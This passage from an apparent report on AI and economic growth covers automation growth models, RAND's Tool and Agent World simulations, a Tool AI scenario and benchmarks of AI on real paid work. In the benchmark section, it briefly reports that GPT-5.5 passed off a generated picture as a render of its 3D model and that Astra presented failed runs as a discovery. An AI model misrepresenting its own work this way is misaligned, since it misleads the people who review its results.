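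For comparison, solar power grew from about 32 TWh in 2010 to 2,000 TWh in 2024, doubling roughly every 2.3 years. This is one of the fastest expansions of any large energy technology. For Davidson and Hadshar's estimate to hold, the entire industrial base, including its slowest parts, would have to grow more than twice as fast. But solar manufacturers needed human workers and had to find customers, whereas a robot economy could build for its own expansion.

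Physical processes don't rule out a doubling time of one year. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, and concrete reaches most of its strength within a month. Building the chip plant and its suppliers takes longer, and a shortage of one essential part would hold back all the rest. Growth would also start from a small base, so even if the number of capable robots doubled every year, going from 100,000 to a billion would take about 13 years. Converting car factories to robot production could shorten this by raising the starting number.

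Not every step toward this outcome needs AGI:

| Step | Human-level cognitive generality | Cheap, reliable robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning an existing plant | No | No |
| Welding, sorting or driving | No | Yes, specialized ones |
| Loading and packing in many different workplaces | No, but broad physical skill | Yes |
| Assembling robots in a standard factory | No | Yes |
| Directing human workers in every industry | Yes | No |
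| Running the whole supply chain without people | Yes | Yes |

The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used robots to help assemble robots in highly automated factories for more than twenty years, but people design the products, repair unusual faults and manage the suppliers. A system that did this work without people would need general cognitive ability, because it would have to solve problems it had not seen before, such as a flooded mine or faulty parts from a supplier.

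If people keep these jobs, they become the bottleneck, like the assembly workers in the pump factory, but the gain could still be very large. If robots did nine tenths of an industry's work and all its workers moved to the remaining tenth, output could rise as much as tenfold, provided the industry could also get ten times the materials and power and sell what it made.

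## What human-level general AI adds in growth models

As long as people do some of the work, that work eventually limits output. In growth models of AGI, machines can do all the work, which removes this limit. Most of these models include physical work, so their "AGI" means AGI as this report uses the term, plus robots that can do any manual job.

### Growth when machines build machines

In the standard growth model, output depends on capital K and labor L:

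Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

A is technology that makes workers more productive, and α, capital's share of income, is about a third. If a country doubles its machines and buildings but not its workforce, output rises by only 26 percent, while the cost of replacing worn-out equipment doubles. Investment alone therefore can't sustain growth. Rich countries keep growing because their technology keeps improving.

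Now suppose machines can do everything workers do. Trammell and Korinek use the simplest possible version:

Y = A × K + B × L

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and B is a worker's output. Doubling the machines doubles what they produce, however few people there are. If owners reinvest a share s of the machines' output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, then

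growth in machines = s × A − d

The robots in the earlier example cost $100,000 with their supporting equipment and produced $60,000 a year, so A was 0.6. The table assumes that a tenth of the machines wears out each year. The number of robots still grew by 50 percent a year because the owners reinvested everything. At a more ordinary saving rate of 25 percent, it would grow by only 5 percent a year.

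| Yearly output per dollar of machines | 25% reinvested | 50% reinvested | 100% reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | −2.5% | 5% | 20% |
| $0.60 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| $1.20 | 20% | 50% | 110% |

So replacing all labor doesn't guarantee fast growth. If robots stayed expensive relative to what they produce, a country could have machines capable of every job and grow no faster than it does today. But if research keeps raising A, growth speeds up every year. Trammell and Korinek find that, under the usual assumptions about saving, this acceleration continues even if people save less as they become richer.

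### How complete does the replacement have to be?

In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, machines can drive growth by themselves without being perfect substitutes for people. The main condition is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor rises above one. It is now at or below one, so a shortage of labor holds back output. Above one, labor's share of income falls toward zero. They call any AI that raises the elasticity above one "transformative", defining the term by how production works, whereas this report defines it by the size of the economic change.

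Natural resources could still get in the way, because nobody can manufacture land. If resources keep a fixed share of income, long-run growth per person is

growth = TFP growth ÷ (1 − share of income that goes to capital)

With TFP growth of 1 percent and a capital share of 33 percent, the model gives growth of 1.5 percent a year. If machines took over labor's share and resources kept 5 percent, the capital share would be 95 percent and growth would be 20 percent. This result depends on the resource share staying at 5 percent. If industry can't economize on resources, their share rises as they become scarce, and growth slows. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is far off, since people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

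Consumption could grow quickly even if automation were limited to the industries that make machines. Suppose mines, factories and power stations can expand without workers, while restaurants and hospitals still need them. If consumer services follow the standard model with α at a third, and machines increase by 20 percent a year, consumption grows by almost 7 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case. If people and machines were poorer substitutes in consumer services, better equipment would soon stop helping and consumption would grow slowly. One of them has looked for early signs in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and found little.

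### Models of the transition

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled the path to full automation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). The share of tasks that machines can do rises to 100 percent over 20 years in one scenario and over five in another. These timelines are assumptions, so the scenarios describe what happens on the way to AGI but don't predict when it will arrive.

The outcome depends on a race between automation and the building of machines. Let b be the share of tasks that machines can do, and measure K by the number of workers the machines could replace. If

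K/b < L/(1 − b)

the country has too few machines for all the tasks they could do, so people still do some of them. One more machine then adds as much as one more worker, even though some tasks remain beyond any machine. If a country's machines can do three times as much work as its people, this happens once b passes 75 percent. As long as automation stays ahead of machine building, the economy grows as if machines could do everything. The growth that these models associate with AGI can therefore begin somewhat before AGI does.

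In Korinek and Suh's calibrated scenarios, wages rise at first because people concentrate on the tasks only they can do. Wages then fall and stay low. Trammell and Korinek consider the early rise robust but are less sure about the fall, because the historical data are consistent with very different wage levels after full automation.

GATE, a model by Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, includes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* finds that growth in GATE may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of all economically useful tasks, which is well short of AGI. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks, a range that includes the 62.4 percent of American work that is cognitive.

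These figures describe growth while automation is spreading quickly. Output could double when 30 percent of work becomes free, which would add 19 percentage points to annual growth if the doubling took four years, but only 7 if it took ten. GATE's high growth at 30 percent automation therefore probably reflects how fast automation is spreading as much as how far it has spread. Trammell and Korinek describe parts of such models as speculative.

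Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* is about the long run, when computing power can do every kind of work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. As computing power becomes abundant, machines take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but nobody can earn more than it costs to do the same work by computer. Output then grows with the supply of computing power, and labor's share of income approaches zero.

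Restrepo doesn't say how long this takes, but the supply of chips gives a rough idea. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual workers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is about 0.3 percent of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, so even AGI software this good would add little to the workforce at first. The stock of chips has doubled about every ten months, and at that rate there would be as many virtual workers as human ones after about seven years.

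### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compared the two extremes directly for RAND. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as people and can copy themselves. The two economies start out identical in 2025 and differ in how they produce:

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × people)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (people + ω × agents))^(1−α)

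Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. The number of agents depends on how much computing power the economy buys and how many agents each unit supports. In both worlds, research improves the technology A. Tools let each human researcher do the work of 1.1 to 1.9 researchers, while in Agent World the agents do research themselves, each doing the work of up to 20 people.

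Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations up to 2045 with different combinations.

| | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Average GDP in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Tools therefore add about 0.2 percentage points a year. Agent World grows 3.8 points faster than Tool World on average, with a median difference of 2.6.

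The most important input is the number of agents per unit of computing power, which Sytsma varies from 0.00001 to 0.01. Spending on computing, which ranges from 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP, also matters a lot. In about 2 percent of the simulations, agents are so scarce and so little better than people that Agent World grows slightly more slowly than Tool World. So an economy could have AGI and gain nothing from it for twenty years because running it costs too much.

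Agent World is otherwise an optimistic case. The agents are safe, displaced workers cause no disruption, and there is no explicit shortage of electricity. An agent that lays bricks also costs no more than one that does accounts.

### How much of the gap is assumed?

Sytsma acknowledges that human population growth limits Tool World by definition. Agent World has no such limit, so it almost has to grow faster. The simulations show how large the gap is under these assumptions, but they are not evidence that tools can't raise growth.

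Tool World also leaves out most of what AI tools do. AI doesn't appear in its production equation, so the tools help researchers but give accountants, programmers and factory managers no direct benefit. The estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel measure that direct benefit. Aghion and Bunel's TFP gain of 6.8 percent in ten years is more than twice the total gain in Tool World after twenty. Sytsma points out that 0.2 points a year is close to Acemoglu's estimate, but the two figures measure different things, and a full account of tool AI would include both.

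Real economies will probably fall between the two worlds for a long time. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes this middle case, in which machines can do some essential tasks alone and people must do the rest. If half of all work became free, output could rise at most fourfold. That limit is higher than the average gain in Agent World, so a gain of that size doesn't have to come from machines fully replacing people.

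Sytsma suggests that partial use of agents captures only a fraction of the benefit. In simulations where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, they add little to growth. Where they make up at least 90 percent, the reported advantage over Tool World by 2045 varies between passages, from 15 to more than 30 points a year.

This apparent threshold is partly arithmetic. If agents are 10 percent of all researchers, total research staff is 1.1 times the human staff. At 50 percent it is twice the human staff, at 90 percent ten times and at 99 percent a hundred times. Most of the increase comes at the highest shares, so growth would seem to take off there even if every agent added the same amount. The share also depends on the other inputs. Agents dominate research in simulations where they are cheap and capable, and such agents would raise growth under any policy.

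Sytsma also calculates how much Tool World's safety or stability would have to be worth to make up for its lower output through 2045. The result is between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, with the lower figure for a very cautious planner. It would be smaller if Tool World included the direct benefits of tools.

### Why the GDP gap looks larger than the growth gap

If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 5.8 percent a year while the other grows by 2.0 percent, the first is about 2.1 times as large after 20 years. But Sytsma reports that Agent World's GDP is 3.6 times Tool World's, on average. Both figures can be right, because compounding many different growth rates and then averaging the results gives a larger number than compounding the average growth rate.

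Suppose Agent World gains 2.6 percent a year on Tool World in nine simulations and 14.6 percent a year in a tenth. The average gain is 3.8 percent a year, which compounds to a factor of 2.1 over 20 years. But by then Agent World is 1.7 times as large as Tool World in each of the nine simulations and 15 times as large in the tenth, so the average factor is 3.0. In Sytsma's results, Agent World is hundreds of times larger or more in a few simulations, which raises the average factor even further.

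The median is a better guide to the typical simulation. The median advantage of 2.6 points compounds to a ratio of about 1.7, so in roughly half of the simulations Agent World ends up less than 1.7 times as large as Tool World. A ratio of 1.7 would still be a very large difference between two rich countries.

### Does automated research compound?

AGI could affect research well before it affected total output. Ten million virtual workers would be a tiny addition to the world's workforce, but there are only about 10 million human researchers, so assigning all the virtual workers to research would double the number of researchers. Ten months later, at the recent rate of chip production, there would be three times as many researchers as before AGI.

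Whether more research leads to ever faster growth depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek use a standard equation:

growth of technology = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β

R is research effort and A is the level of technology. A low λ means extra researchers mostly get in each other's way, and a high β means each advance makes the next one much harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/β at about a third for the whole economy, so a permanent 1 percent increase in research eventually raises technology by about a third of a percent.

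If machines do the research, better technology also pays for more research. A third of a percent improvement in technology raises output by the same percentage, which pays for a third of a percent more research. That research improves technology by another ninth of a percent, the next round adds a twenty-seventh, and so on. Because each gain is a third of the one before, they add up to only half a percent, so the feedback increases the total gain without making it explode. If that ratio were above one, each gain would be larger than the last.

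| Field | Estimated λ/β |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 |
| Whole economy, allowing for the lower average ability of added researchers | about 3/5 |
| AI software | above 1 |
| Semiconductors | about 5 |

The second row matters because a company can run copies of its best AI researcher, whereas a country that expands its research workforce has to hire less able people. The last two rows suggest that AI research could be self-reinforcing even if most science isn't. But progress in chips and software also drew on other industries, so these two ratios are probably too high for a field working alone.

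The ratio above which growth accelerates falls as machines take over more of production. It is one if output still depends on workers, and about two thirds if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is exactly one, because extra machines then become part of the feedback loop. If machines can do all production, growth accelerates at any ratio, at least until resources run short.

Several things could weaken the loop. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, so a million researchers may not finish much sooner than a thousand. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard models wrongly assume adding researchers can speed up progress without limit, though it still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion. Research may also need data from real factories and customers, and this data accumulates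 only as fast as the economy grows. And a firm has less reason to develop a product that a competitor will make obsolete in a month.

Partly automated research has bottlenecks of its own. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), shows that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks limit progress. For example, AI might design a cancer drug in a day, but the clinical trial would still take years.

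### A 0.6 percent gain or a singularity

Two 2026 papers co-written by Anton Korinek reach very different results about research. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues find that AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI fully automates software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. That economy reaches a singularity within six years.

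In the Anthropic Institute's model, AI doesn't change the share of GDP that goes to research, so when GDP is 32 percent above the path without AI, research spending is too. With an elasticity of 0.35, the extra research eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but most of that gain comes decades later. New ideas don't automate any further work in the model, because the assumed gain per use already covers self-improving AI. The authors describe their estimate for research as probably a lower bound.

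Davidson and colleagues include two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips help software developers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads quickly enough.

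If research effort rose to ten times its current level instead of 1.3 times, the growth of ideas in the Anthropic Institute's equation would at first jump from 1.7 percent a year to about 17 percent. The stock of ideas would eventually settle at about 2.2 times its previous path. Automated research could therefore produce a boom even without an explosion. The 0.6 percent is weak evidence that research won't matter, because the model doesn't include AI multiplying the number of researchers.

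The singularity is no more reliable as a forecast. It comes from what Davidson and colleagues call a simple simulation, and it depends on past trends in AI progress continuing after people are no longer involved. In this simulation, an AI that could do all software research and little else is almost enough for explosive growth, even though it would not be AGI. In practice, such an AI would probably soon build broader systems, so AGI might follow shortly.

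### Why Moll and Imas expect less

Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, and they accept that a textbook growth model with harmless-looking inputs can produce explosive growth. Yet they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, because such explosive growth would require all five assumptions Moll listed in response to the Anthropic Institute's model to hold: fast automation, continued spending on what AI automates, enough demand, no major cyber incident, and automated research.

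The most serious reply is that some of these assumptions can replace one another. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, full automation of production raises growth dramatically even if research never speeds up. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automated software research does so with very little automation elsewhere. If each of the five assumptions had an independent 60 percent chance, all of them would hold in about 8 percent of cases. If either fast automation or automated research were enough alongside the other three, the chance of double-digit growth would be 18 percent, which is still unlikely.

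Consumer spending gives a stronger reason to doubt very fast growth. Moll and Imas expect people to keep buying things that AI can't fully provide, such as services based on personal relationships, goods that need scarce materials, and work too messy to automate. Investment partly answers this objection, because GDP also counts the robots and power stations that companies buy from one another. An economy that builds machines to build more machines could grow very fast for a while before consumers noticed, but only if investors believed that someone would eventually want the output.

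The same problem affects demand in general. An AI agent doesn't spend a wage as a new worker would, and most of its earnings go to people who already own a lot. Governments could respond by giving everyone an income or a stake in capital, though they might not act within a few years. Growiec and colleagues discuss such policies as remedies for inequality, but the policies would also support demand.

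The cyber assumption seems easier to relax. An economy growing by 10 percent a year would make up a one-time loss of 5 percent of GDP in about six months. Repeated attacks would do more harm, especially if they made companies afraid to connect AI to important systems.

Optimists also cite history. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, one participant points out that growth has accelerated before and that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up. This shows that factories, cities and institutions can change that fast. But those countries could copy technology and sell to richer customers abroad. Moll and Imas are writing about advanced economies, which have no one to catch up with.

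Today's ordinary growth figures can't settle whether growth will explode. Trammell and Korinek note that if an acceleration begins in research, the economy will show very little sign of it beforehand. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so a slow start wouldn't prove that growth will never explode.

If they are right about the next 15 years, growth could stay at 4 or 5 percent even if AGI arrives. In the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, growth reaches about the same rate by 2030 with AI that can do only half of cognitive work.

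## Scenarios that rule out AGI or freeze capabilities

People might decide not to build AGI, or AI might stop improving before anyone can build it. Writers have worked through both scenarios to see how much the economy would still change.

### The Tool AI scenario

In the Tool AI scenario for 2035, part of Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers describe a deliberate choice to develop Tool AI. They define it as advanced, controllable systems, "often narrow in scope," that speed up progress while people keep making the judgments. They explore whether such systems could bring many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI.

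AI could plausibly transform much of science, medicine and manufacturing without being AGI. A model that predicts protein shapes can help a drug company even if it can't negotiate contracts, and software that tunes a cement kiln doesn't need abilities outside that task. RAND's Tool World scenario leaves out uses like the kiln software.

The scenario depends on developers investing in tools rather than more autonomous systems, even when customers would pay more for AI that works unsupervised. Voluntary restraint would be hard to sustain, since any company that built more autonomous systems could take its rivals' customers. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* therefore argues for preventing uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while building many other kinds of AI, along with institutions to manage them. The Tool AI scenario would also share the gains through national and regional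 funds that own stakes in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens.

Petrini and Erkers report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. A commenter on the Foresight Institute's launch post was surprised, because only one of 39 people in the commenter's own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents. A project member replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim stage that would let society build AGI later, when society was better prepared. Neither group is a representative sample, and the institute notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse the scenario. If the reply is right, though, most supporters of Tool AI don't want the economy to go without AGI permanently.

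The same reader expected less poverty than the scenario describes. If AI automates office work, demand for physical work should rise and lift most people out of poverty, at least until robots can do those jobs too. In the extreme case of the model by Korinek and colleagues, pay is also higher outside cognitive occupations.

### Do the tools remain tools?

The definition limits both the range of subjects a system covers and how much it does on its own, but a system can meet one limit without meeting the other. It can be narrow in subject and still act alone, like a driverless car, or cover every subject and only answer questions. The Foresight Institute wants both limits, but "often narrow" allows for some broad tools, and a fleet of robots or an automated factory presumably does a lot without human approval.

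Human approval can also become a formality. Suppose AI prepares one action a minute for the factory maintenance engineer, such as ordering a part or changing the production schedule. If the engineer spends five minutes reviewing each action, the work proceeds at a sixth of the AI's speed. Approving each one in five seconds keeps the work at almost full speed, but the AI is then working much like an autonomous agent. Erkers discussed this trade-off between safety and speed on the Future of Life Institute Podcast.

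The time that real oversight takes limits how much AI tools can raise output. Suppose AI helps with half of all work, and directing and checking it takes a quarter of the time the work used to take. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output could rise by up to 78 percent, compared with fourfold if the same work needed no people. Spread over ten years, the 78 percent rise would add almost six percentage points to annual growth. Like the fourfold figure, it is an upper bound, but it shows that keeping people in charge is compatible with a very large gain in the level of output.

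Each tool could be narrow, but together the tools would have to do a wide range of work, since half of all work amounts to about 80 percent of cognitive work.

### If AI progress stopped

In another scenario, AI stops improving and companies have ten years to make the most of what exists. The scenario is meant only to separate the effect of using AI from the effect of improving it. Unlike the plateau scenarios described earlier, it includes no claim about whether or why progress will stop.

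In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel predicted that if AI progress stopped then, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would go away. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. The models were mediocre at all of these tasks and, unlike a human editor, didn't get better with practice.

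Patel thinks detailed written instructions don't solve the problem. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. Summaries carried over from one session to the next also lose details. Patel found that a coding agent would undo an improvement he had worked out with it because the reason for the improvement was missing from the summary.

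Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic, had argued the opposite on Patel's show. Bricken said that even if progress stalled completely, AI should automate white-collar work within five years, because the work is so valuable and data on its tasks is so easy to collect. But in the stall they had in mind, developers would keep training models for particular jobs with existing methods. If the models themselves froze, new data wouldn't help.

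Whether Bricken or Patel is right depends on how much the same task varies between companies. The catalogue of occupations behind Acemoglu's estimate lists 19,265 tasks. Training AI for all of them at $1 million each would cost about $19 billion, far less than the more than $400 billion that the largest technology companies invested in 2025. But if each of a million firms needed its own version of a hundred tasks at the same price, the total would be $100 trillion. Bricken's position is therefore strong for work that follows common standards, such as bookkeeping, and Patel's for work that depends on one employer's habits and tastes.

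Patel's limit leaves room for a large change. A quarter of cognitive employment is about 16 percent of all work. If AI did that work for free and every displaced worker moved to another job, output would rise by 40 percent under the ceiling formula with an elasticity of 0.5. If AI cost a tenth as much as the workers, the gain would be 25 percent. Real gains would be smaller, since Patel said "less than" a quarter and many displaced workers wouldn't find equally productive jobs. But a fraction of these gains would exceed Acemoglu's forecast.

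### AI on paid and realistic work

Exam scores don't settle the argument, because an exam supplies everything the candidate needs to know. Several newer tests use real assignments instead.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or roughly 25 hours and $580 each. Human judges compare the AI's result with the one a professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the current figure is probably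 higher.

Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent with a budget of up to $150 per project. Trying it on all 240 projects would cost up to $36,000 and replace about $22,000 worth of professional work, if its successes were of average value. A company that picked suitable projects in advance could save money with the same model.

AI isn't yet good at checking such work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models. With this judge, GPT-5.5's success rate was 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent with human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator rather than rendered from the crude 3D model it had built. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. OpenAI found a smaller gap on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. The automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than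 the experts agreed with one another.

The choice of tasks matters as well. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for selecting fields by their share of GDP. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design and finance. Choosing fields this way is good for tracking the most advanced AI, but a forecast of national output also needs the ordinary fields they leave out, such as government and real estate.

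Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. The models met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. Astra, for example, ran an experiment with a limit so tight that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for an employee.

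OpenAI measures how well its agents do research tasks that its staff give them. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks involving code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so part of the rise since March could come from choosing more suitable tasks.

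The table shows what such success rates could mean for a task that takes a person three hours, if someone checks every result and redoes failed work from scratch.

| Agent's success rate | Time saved if checking takes 30 minutes | Time saved if checking takes 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | −25% |
| 46% | 29% | −4% |
| 79% | 62% | 29% |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because a company can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again. But an agent that succeeds about half the time can be useful or a nuisance, depending on how long its work takes to check.

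### What a freeze would mean now

The 2.5 percent score supports Patel's view of a freeze in 2025, since that year's agents could rarely complete a whole project. The rise to 15.8 percent fits Douglas and Bricken's view better. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes how AI developers now buy practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. But the models also grew and the methods improved, so the rise doesn't show that task data alone would have been enough.

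Patel argued that there is little point in training models on every program beforehand if they will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI isn't near. But industry can still automate work without AGI by training AI one skill at a time, provided each skill is common enough to justify the cost of training.

Douglas and Bricken also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would reliably do someone's taxes, including finding the receipts and emailing people for missing invoices. Patel gave even odds that AI would do this for a small business by 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Computer use has improved fast, but few people would trust their taxes to a system that fails more than a quarter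 of the time.

The formula from the three-scenario model gives a rough estimate of the productivity gain if AI capabilities froze in late 2026. In mid-2026, AI could affect at least 14 percent of all work, with a log gain of 0.30 to 0.45 per use. If people came to use it for all of that work, TFP would rise by 2.5 to 3.8 percent. At the recent pace of adoption, this would take about ten years, provided no large group of firms held out. Companies would also find new uses for the same models. If these doubled the affected share, the gain would be 5 to 7.6 percent, a range that includes Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 6.8 percent. The gain would raise the level of TFP but not its long-run growth rate, and it would require no further progress in AI.

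### Which missing abilities hold back deployment

Reliability matters most for office work because it determines how much checking people have to do. Errors compound over a long task, so an agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95 percent of the time completes the task in 36 percent of attempts. If a separate check catches and fixes half of the errors, the rate rises to 60 percent with the same agent. The Center for AI Safety similarly had one AI critique another's work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out, and got better results. Tests, checklists and a narrower range of tasks can also raise reliability.

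A small improvement can have a sudden effect if it makes the work good enough to accept. Epoch AI dropped one basic chart task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that step, which didn't require a model that could do the rest of their jobs.

Learning on the job is harder to improve, and Patel's complaint still applies. Hong and colleagues found the models weak at picking up patterns from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart in the wrong style. But partial solutions exist. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Patel that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) plus some practice and feedback would probably handle the podcast tasks. Greenblatt thinks people learn much the same way, and that AI is worse mainly at judging its own work and at learning from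 few examples. If a company retrained a model every week on its editors' corrections, the model would still be an editing tool rather than AGI.

An AI that could learn any job as well as a human can, however, would come very close to AGI, because it could learn most of the cognitive work it can't yet do. Patel gives even odds of such a system by 2032, and later wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it may take five to ten years from December 2025.

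Long tasks may be less of an obstacle than they appear. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed at least one human intervention. Agents that need such help fall short of full automation, but they can still save a lot of labor. If a person steps in twice for 15 minutes during a six-hour task, the agent has done 92 percent of it. Longer tasks also aren't always harder. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates did not fall as projects got longer, and agents failed at some quick jobs such as transcribing music.

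For factories, construction and transport, physical skill matters more than any of these. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares robot control systems by their odds of beating an older system, π0. The best system's odds rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous twelve. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent. Playground sells robot evaluations, and it acknowledges that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. This progress doesn't require AGI, which doesn't cover manual skill.

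### Is "short of AGI" a stable category?

Useful systems tend to become more general. A customer who buys AI to diagnose faults will soon want it to order the parts too, and each exception the system learns to handle makes it less narrow. General models can also outperform specialized ones at the tasks the specialized models were built for. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's robot ranking, ahead of every system built specifically to control robots.

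The boundary between AGI and less capable AI is unclear. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's latest model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. That definition leaves out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. By the stricter definition used in this report, a model that can't meet one research group's standards for an employee is still some way from AGI. But a forecaster who adopted Mollick's definition could soon attribute the same economic change to AGI.

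*AI in 2035*, a hopeful scenario written in late 2025, shows how hard it can be to keep AGI out of a scenario. It assumes no fundamental leap toward AGI and no generally useful commercial agents for ten years, but it also assumes that AI learns continually and needs 100 to 1,000 times less computing power. According to Patel, AI that really learned on the job could pool the lessons from all its copies and, in effect, learn every job at once. So the scenario is consistent only if its AI's continual learning stays well below the human level.

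AI that helps with software may also shorten the time until AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed with much of Patel's essay but gave a 50% chance of flexible learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. He expects AI that codes better than any person to speed up AI research, so abilities that seem a decade away would arrive soon after it. The agents in OpenAI's report already do part of that research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

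This is a good reason to doubt that an economy will have powerful tools for decades and never get AGI, but it doesn't show that the tools need AGI to change industry. If AGI arrives in 2029, many factories will not have finished installing the AI of 2026, and historians may credit AGI with savings that the older systems could have delivered.

Some AI will also stay limited because limited AI is cheaper. Kan and colleagues point out that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. A plant that inspects bottles doesn't need a model that can also prove theorems, so it will probably keep a small, cheap one.

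A company can also use a general model as a tool by restricting what the model may do. A bank might let AI prepare loan decisions but give the AI no access to the payment system. This restriction can stay in place however capable the model becomes, but the bank's managers can also lift it quickly. A Tool AI economy that relied on such restrictions would need laws or liability rules to stop companies from lifting them once competitors began to do so.

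## What economists forecast if capabilities advance slowly or rapidly

Forecasters may disagree about AI's economic effects because they disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI would do to the economy. Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and 13 co-authors tried to separate these two causes in a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in March 2026. They asked people to forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and to give each scenario a probability.

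The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on geopolitical questions. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours and experts earned $100 an hour, but only 3 percent of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it. Just two of the 69 economists came from the list of well-known names. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but weighting the answers to correct for these differences changed the results little.

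### Ability without adoption

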